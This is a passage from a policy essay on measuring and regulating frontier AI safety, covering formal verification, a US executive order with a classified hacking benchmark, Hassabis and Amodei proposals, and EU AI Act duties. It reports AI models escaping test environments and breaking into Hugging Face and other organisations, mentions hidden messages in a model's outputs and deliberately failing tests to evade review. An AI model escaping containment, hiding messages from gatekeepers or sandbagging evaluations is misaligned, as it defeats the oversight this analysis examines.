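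Dickson asks, more practically, how an inspector can know that the machine in the room is the one described in the proof. The machine might have a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Ammann replies that cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could tie a proof to a particular system, though the hardware must then be trustworthy too. Dickson expects any such proof to need continuous physical inspection to back it up. If so, inspectors would again see more than the inspected side wants to show.

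### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

In 2024, writing proofs about even simple software took a lot of scarce expert labour. By late 2026, AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of major theorems, including one proof that was millions of lines long. Labour is therefore a much smaller obstacle than when Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal. They had anticipated this and planned to have AI search for proofs, while people trusted only the small program that checks them.

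Proofs about neural networks have so far covered only networks far smaller than leading AI models. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe an annual contest in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. They call neural network verification "an open problem".

A typical problem is to prove that an image classifier will keep the same label for one picture as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The tool calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each artificial neuron could take. These ranges are wider than the true ones, so if they leave the answer unclear, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The number of cases can grow very quickly. One set of problems in the contest uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.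 Each network has only 300 neurons, but if every neuron can be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and the tools have to rule out nearly all of them in bulk.

The contest also includes VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what these tools can usefully verify. Computing power is part of the limit, since the contest allows each tool at most one graphics processor and six hours per set. But for larger networks, one of the tools, NNV, already switches to a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

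A proof about one picture covers more altered versions of it than anyone could test, but gives no assurance about any other picture. The contest's proofs are also harder for outsiders to check than they ideally should be. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A claimed proof therefore stands unless another tool finds a counterexample.

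Some of the difficulty may be permanent. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, though many cases are easy and a solution, once found, is quick to check.

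Ammann agrees that large models are intractable to verify and proposes verifying their outputs instead. A model would propose an action, such as a schedule for a power grid, and a "gatekeeper" would let it through only with a proof that the action meets the specification. A hostile model might still hide a message in its choice among several safe answers. To prevent this, Ammann would require a second proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the model could only give it or withhold it. Few practical problems have just one correct answer, so Ammann would also accept a limit on how much information the choice could carry.

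### Writing down harm

Better proof methods do not make the world model accurate. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

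The sharpest dispute is about machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that the risk from each sequence stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus harms people would mean simulating whole human bodies for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In a separate paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that the machines formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

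Ammann answers that a model can be safe without being precise. To rule out infection, it would be enough to check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence that might let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. This is a good reply to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson notes that somebody could also use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, without an infectious virus. The 2024 proposal also includes a more modest idea, a machine that provably rejects a fixed list of known pathogens. Its specification is much easier to write, but the machine would not stop a pathogen missing from the list.

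A specification is even harder to write for a chatbot. Wallin and Reddie (*Time to Act*, 2023) point out that requirements such as fairness or compliance with international law have no common mathematical definition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how. A rule against advice that the model "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, and Duan saw the same obstacle in building an honesty benchmark. A measurable proxy for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising for it, after which the system can satisfy the proxy while doing harm.

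Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, an engineer can define a collision, even though nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Proponents also reject Dickson's claim that they promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities and that the aim is a quantifiable risk. This answers Dickson's charge, but the probabilities still depend on the model.

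Ammann mainly replies that narrow domains are enough to begin with. Power grids and supply chains have well-understood dynamics, and many separate guarantees could together protect much of the infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. This criticism is fair, because the rules in California and elsewhere are mainly about general-purpose models. A proof that a grid controller is safe is worth having, but it does not show that a general-purpose model is safe to release.

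### Britain's programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the idea through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 proposal. According to an early description, the programme would develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". It aimed to show that AI could run valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

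In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled one of the programme's main parts, which would have paid a team to train specialised AI to write models and proofs. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of those skills anyway. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes him as saying that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The programme moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing specifications and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to releasing general-purpose models, but ARIA concluded that companies were already making high-risk AI openly available.

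Ammann conceded in a May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

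Software is a more promising subject for proof because a program is already a formal object, so a model can match it much more closely. About a decade ago, an American military research programme showed that verified components, including the core of an operating system called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

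OpenAI's models might have stayed inside their test environment in July 2026 if someone had proved that the software-fetching service had no exploitable flaw. Such a proof would not have required anyone to define harm or understand the models, but it would have ruled out only this one way out.

Governments that want to limit the models themselves still lack a specification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) before anyone builds or releases the model. They found AI safety too poorly understood to work out how to verify such an agreement, so they analysed limits on training compute as a proxy.

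## The classified American benchmark and the proposed standards body

In 2026 the United States government set up a new system for reviewing frontier models before release, without any public agreement on what a safe model is. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to build a test of how well AI models can hack, choose a threshold, and keep the testing process classified. The resulting definition of a safe model may be testable, but the government shares it with very few people, while advocates of measurable standards want a definition that is both testable and shared.

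### What the order requires

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities", broadly meaning skill at finding software flaws and breaking into computers. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision but must consult other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

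In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These organisations, which the government helps choose, get early use of the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

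Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a legal journal, the president could not lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

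The 150-kiloton limit separated legal tests from illegal ones, but the NSA's threshold only determines which models the government asks to examine. The order sets no score at which officials must object to a release, and no penalty for releasing a model they consider dangerous. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

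The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

### Ninety minutes

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government sent Anthropic a separate directive to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over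 the secrecy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The article called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had neither run a formal test nor agreed a threshold with anyone. A rule against any model with a known jailbreak would have applied to many other models. FAR.AI's testers cheaply broke two rival companies' safeguards but not Fable 5's, though Anthropic may have strengthened Fable 5's safeguards after June.

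The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports and had never before used that power to control access to a model. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the rules are poorly suited to controlling access to models. The bureau could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

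Anthropic regained permission to offer Mythos 5, at first only to undisclosed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. OpenAI had confirmed on June 26 that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. There was no public order. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

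Treating similar models alike is at least the beginning of a rule, but neither the public nor other developers knew which capabilities officials had compared, or how similar a model had to be to face restriction. The two cases show that a government can restrict a model without a shared definition of safety. But without that definition, another company that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not have worked out what to change.

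They also make it harder to call the review voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later reached much the same conclusion. A company can refuse a review, but it has to consider what might happen after it launches. Suppose that switching off a product customers already use costs a company five times as much per day as delaying a new one. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would then cost as much as a 90-day delay. The company should accept a 30-day review if that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by more than 33 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if customers were slow to come back.

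### The seven-page framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as saying that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Parts of the framework leaked after the White House went through it with companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source (its developer does not let others download it), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the model together. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment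 with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company limits its own employees' access.

"State-of-the-art" is a relative term, like AILuminate's "Good". A model loses that status when better ones appear, even though it is still just as good at hacking. If the leaked wording is accurate, a newcomer could release a model next year with the same abilities that brought this year's leaders under review, without being asked to submit it.

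Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, creates a larger gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one, so a check before release matters more for open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the excluded models include the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Some makers of open models also dislike the exclusion, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

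The limit on employees' access addresses a weakness in many proposals, which ignore what a company does with a model before releasing it. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, when staff may already have been using them for months.

Several groups have tried to get the text. Protect Democracy requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from both sides of politics had asked the White House to publish it. The first response to the lawsuit was 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials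 who took part in the discussions.

On October 30 the government identified 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may get early access to a model. The government drew up the lists of partners from the companies' confidential customer lists. It cited a draft of the executive order from May as the legal authority for the scheme.

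The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that protects only properly classified information. In August the White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only parts of it. As of early November no court had ruled on the refusal, and the framework remained secret.

### Secret questions and secret rules

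The order contains no explanation for the secrecy, but there are good reasons to hide a hacking test. A developer that has the questions can train a model to pass, which is why MLCommons hides its official prompts. A developer that wanted to avoid a review under the order could instead train its model to fail the listed tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones.

A good hacking test needs realistic targets and, for grading, worked solutions, which could also help criminals attack real systems or train their own models to do so. The results are sensitive too, since they would show an attacker which model to steal. Classification also protects the questions better than a company's servers do, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

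These are much stronger reasons to hide questions, answers and some results than to hide the rules. MLCommons publishes its definitions of hazards and its cut-offs for each grade, and the NSA could similarly describe the kinds of skill it tests without revealing any tasks. A seven-page description of who may take part, and on what terms, would give little help to an attacker.

Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because a developer that knew it could aim just below it. The Soviet Union did much the same, testing close to the 150-kiloton limit. But outside seismologists needed to know that limit to show that American accusations of Soviet violations rested on a poor correction for geology.

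The companies that the secret threshold is meant to constrain may also be the first to work it out. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and that a developer has its own test, which tracks the NSA's closely. Each time the developer asks whether a model qualifies, it learns which side of the threshold the model is on, while the public learns nothing. If the developer could choose models that halved the remaining range each time, five answers would locate the threshold to within about three points. In practice it would take longer, because a company has few models to ask about.

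The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes, as happened with the US Air Force's secret earthquake estimates. Suppose that one new model in ten has dangerous hacking skills, and that the test catches 90% of those models but also flags 10% of the others. Half of the models it flags would then be harmless. If it flagged only 1% of the others, about ten in eleven flagged models would be dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which of these two cases the NSA's test is closer to, and the NSA may not know either.

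Protect Democracy argued in court that secrecy left California's legislators voting on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and investors committing money under rules they could not read. Semafor reported a more immediate worry in the industry, that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects most to the NSA's director both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch an error. The order's wording is less clear, because the sentence about the director's "determination" could refer only to the threshold, but the order names nobody else to judge individual models. The 1996 test ban, by contrast, separated monitoring from judgement.

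The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA spies on foreign computers, so it would have uses for a model that hacks well. That could make it reluctant to find such a model too dangerous to exist, or keen to keep it from everyone else.

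As one remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings, staff who know both AI and cybersecurity, and contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what the partners do.

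Publishing the criteria would be a clear improvement and would not reveal any test questions. The assessors would help less than the federation suggests. They would have no reason to please Anthropic or OpenAI, but they are paid by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake but might find it harder to contradict their main customer. The public would still have to take the result on trust.

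### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more open system. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which regulates them under federal supervision. The AI body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

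The proposed standards body would begin by choosing a set of benchmarks. A model that reached certain scores would be "Frontier-class", whether open or closed and whatever country it came from. Weaker models would be exempt. At first, companies would submit their frontier models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.

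The body would update these tests perhaps every quarter and replace any that had become too easy. At first it would consult the companies about the tests, then gradually learn to write its own held-out ones. Once the review had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

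Much of the proposal addresses the problems of public benchmarks. Replacing the tests regularly deals with the "rot" that Duan predicted, and held-out tests make it harder to train models to pass. Starting with volunteers gives the testers time to learn. Hassabis also expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, which should encourage companies to volunteer. That incentive could reverse once the review became compulsory, since a company that feared failing would benefit from scoring just below the threshold for review.

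The plan does not define what counts as passing. The opening benchmarks measure general ability, and a high score only brings a model into the system. Later tests measure dangerous skills, but a fixed limit on those skills would eventually block nearly every frontier model, because as models improve, nearly all of them will know enough to help an attacker. The pass mark would therefore have to be based on how well the safeguards hold, perhaps measured by the cost of breaking them, as FAR.AI does. Somebody would still have to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

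It is also unclear how anyone would show that the review works. Testers could run auditing games with models in which researchers have planted a fault. To be 95% confident that a review catches at least nine in ten such models, they would have to catch 29 out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the tests changed substantially every quarter, the testers would need to repeat the exercise each time.

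The order of the steps also matters. The plan sets no date for the held-out tests, while compulsory review "could quickly follow" once the protocol works. If the law required a pass on tests that companies were still helping to write, the companies could train for them.

### Amodei's mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a stricter plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. He wants the government to treat frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

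A government agency could run the tests, or it could license and inspect private testers. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei limits the blocking power to the four named risks and asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic had reason to want this protection because, in the same month, the government ordered the restrictions on its models without a published test.

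Amodei argues for acting now because the risks have become specific. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew how best to test for them, so early rules might have burdened companies without preventing harm. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. He thinks the hacking skills of its Mythos models prove that the danger is real. But they don't show how to measure safety, which aviation regulators can do using decades of crash records and flight tests.

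| | Order of June 2026 | FINRA-style body | FAA-style testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a secret hacking threshold | Those with high enough benchmark scores | Those above a computing threshold |
| What testers look for | Hacking skill | Hacking, biology, deception and other risks | Hacking, biology, loss of control, automated research |
| Who tests | Federal agencies | A body paid for mostly by industry | An agency or licensed private testers |
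| Compulsory? | No | Later, once the review works | Yes |
| Pass mark | None | Not stated | No "unacceptable" risk |

A threshold based on computing power can be applied before training starts, because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, and a model cannot lower that figure by underperforming. Hassabis's benchmarks measure something closer to what matters, but they work only after the model exists and only if it performs as well as it can.

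Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes a third proposal, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American-led international forum. The forum would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Altman also praised Hassabis's plan, as did Elon Musk and the head of Microsoft.

### Money, capture and the missing science

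Agreement among rivals would make a standards body easier to set up, but critics worry that its safety rules could protect the companies that helped write them. The largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated review, while a start-up or an open-source project may not. Exempting weaker models reduces this problem, but a small company would face the full review as soon as its models caught up with the leaders'.

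The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the risk of conflicts of interest by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members, though public members can develop conflicts too. Unlike FINRA, an AI body would also handle information that is itself a national security asset. Its early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for foreign spies.

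Two of the article's three writers formerly held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. The article does not reject the FINRA model but proposes dividing the work into three separately funded parts: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and carrying out evaluations. AI companies would not fund the definitions, but they could pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, that every evaluator could use.

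This seems a better division than the one in the federation's proposal, because it starts with the definitions. An honest tester could still pass dangerous models if the industry had paid for the definition the tester used. But nobody yet knows how to write an adequate definition, and separate funding would not solve that problem. Council on Foreign Relations writers concede that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and that a certificate means little for a system that changes after the test. They also want guaranteed access to models, which companies now grant one release at a time.

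The administration has shown some interest in a standards body. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Two weeks later, however, officials completed the secret framework. In August they told companies they would hold a public event that month to promote it, and in mid-September they were still clearing trusted partners.

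In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led system. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, says the job belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, also attacks the secret framework, calling it a licensing system that may prove more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration attempted. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the unknowns still included which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments.

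## The European Union's legal duties for general-purpose AI models

The European Union made its safety rules for AI models binding before anyone had agreed how to measure safety. The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but it sets no score or failure rate that separates a safe model from an unsafe one. The act is public, unlike the American review framework. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties. If safety rules need a shared, testable definition of safety to work, the Commission should find it hard to prove a breach.

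### From computing power to systemic risk

The act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must generally document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 of the act puts a model in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the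 model. The act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give examples such as major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

No instrument can measure such a risk, so the act uses training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If it exceeds 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. For the most common kind of language model, a developer can estimate training compute, C, from a simple formula:

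C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the limit. Training it on half as much text would stay under the limit.

Developers can do this calculation before training starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the limit or learning that they will. Like the NSA's threshold, the limit only determines which models get closer attention, and crossing it is not a violation.

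The act allows for the limit to be wrong in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but unless the developer demonstrates this, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk, and it explains in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Uncertainty therefore counts against the developer, as it did against the Soviet Union under the Reagan administration, but it leads to extra duties rather than an accusation.

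If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model trained in three years' time with just under the limit would be as capable as one trained with almost 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and it would escape the presumption. The Commission can therefore change the limit and add benchmarks. According to another recital, these measures should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Ren and colleagues found that many public safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. That is a serious fault in a safety test, but it could be useful in a test used only to choose which models need closer examination.

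### Four duties and no pass mark

Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties under Article 55 of the act:

- They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes having people try to make it fail.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
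- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The terms "state of the art" and "adequate" change meaning as the field advances, so legislators do not have to amend the AI Act each time a benchmark becomes outdated. But the act does not specify how much risk may remain after a developer has reduced it.

The definition of a serious incident is more concrete. It covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so to show that the intrusion was a serious incident, a lawyer would probably have to argue that it seriously harmed property.

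### Tiers that developers write themselves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts finished in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. Its safety chapter requires a company that signs it to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define its own measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must then justify why the remaining risk is acceptable.

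The Code requires a measurable threshold without fixing its value, so two companies could treat the same model differently and both follow the Code, if each had justified its choice. For example, both might measure how often a model breaks into a simulated office network, but one might require stronger safeguards above a success rate of 30% and the other above 50%. A model that succeeds 40% of the time would then need those safeguards only at the first company.

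The European arrangement should make disputes like the one over OpenAI's "long-range autonomy" less common, because tiers must be measurable and the AI Office can question the justification. It does not eliminate them, because there is no accepted way to measure a tendency to escape control.

The Code also makes the reporting duty more specific by calling for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack. A company that signed the Code would therefore have more trouble arguing that an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

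A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have complied. One that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

| Document | Status | Value to a model developer |
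|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | In use | A way to demonstrate compliance for now |
| Harmonised standards for general-purpose models | Apparently none yet | Would give a presumption of compliance |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Late | None for the model duties |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Published in 2023 | Useful procedures, but no presumption of compliance |

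*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, acknowledges that delays in preparing standards for high-risk systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This supports the claim that measurement has to come early, because companies would soon be bound by rules they had no agreed technical means of meeting. For general-purpose models, the Code filled that gap, and the duties went ahead. The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code.

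MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports that the Commission's research arm has published six studies with methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement. Companies complain that the duties depend on technical distinctions, such as capability and systemic risk, that are hard to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

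### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2 the Commission has been able to require documents from a developer, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, far more than the maximum under SB 53.

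*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. METR obtained similar access from Anthropic in the autumn, but by invitation. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which should make it easier to keep held-out tests secret. When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

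The Commission can act to prevent harm on weaker evidence than it needs to fine a developer. To impose a fine, it must find that the developer broke a duty intentionally or negligently. It must first send its preliminary findings to the developer, which has at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. To order a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission needs only an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern". In an emergency, it can block a model before opening a case if there appears at first sight to be an infringement.

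It also needs people who can carry out these evaluations. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It calls informal technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for when that is not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests had not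 gone to every developer because the office was already in close contact with some.

### The agents that left their test environments

The first real test of these duties concerns the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models reached the systems of three other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the Commission had asked about security in its first requests to leading developers, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

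On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, published on December 6, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found that either company had broken the rules.

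### Does the act cover a test?

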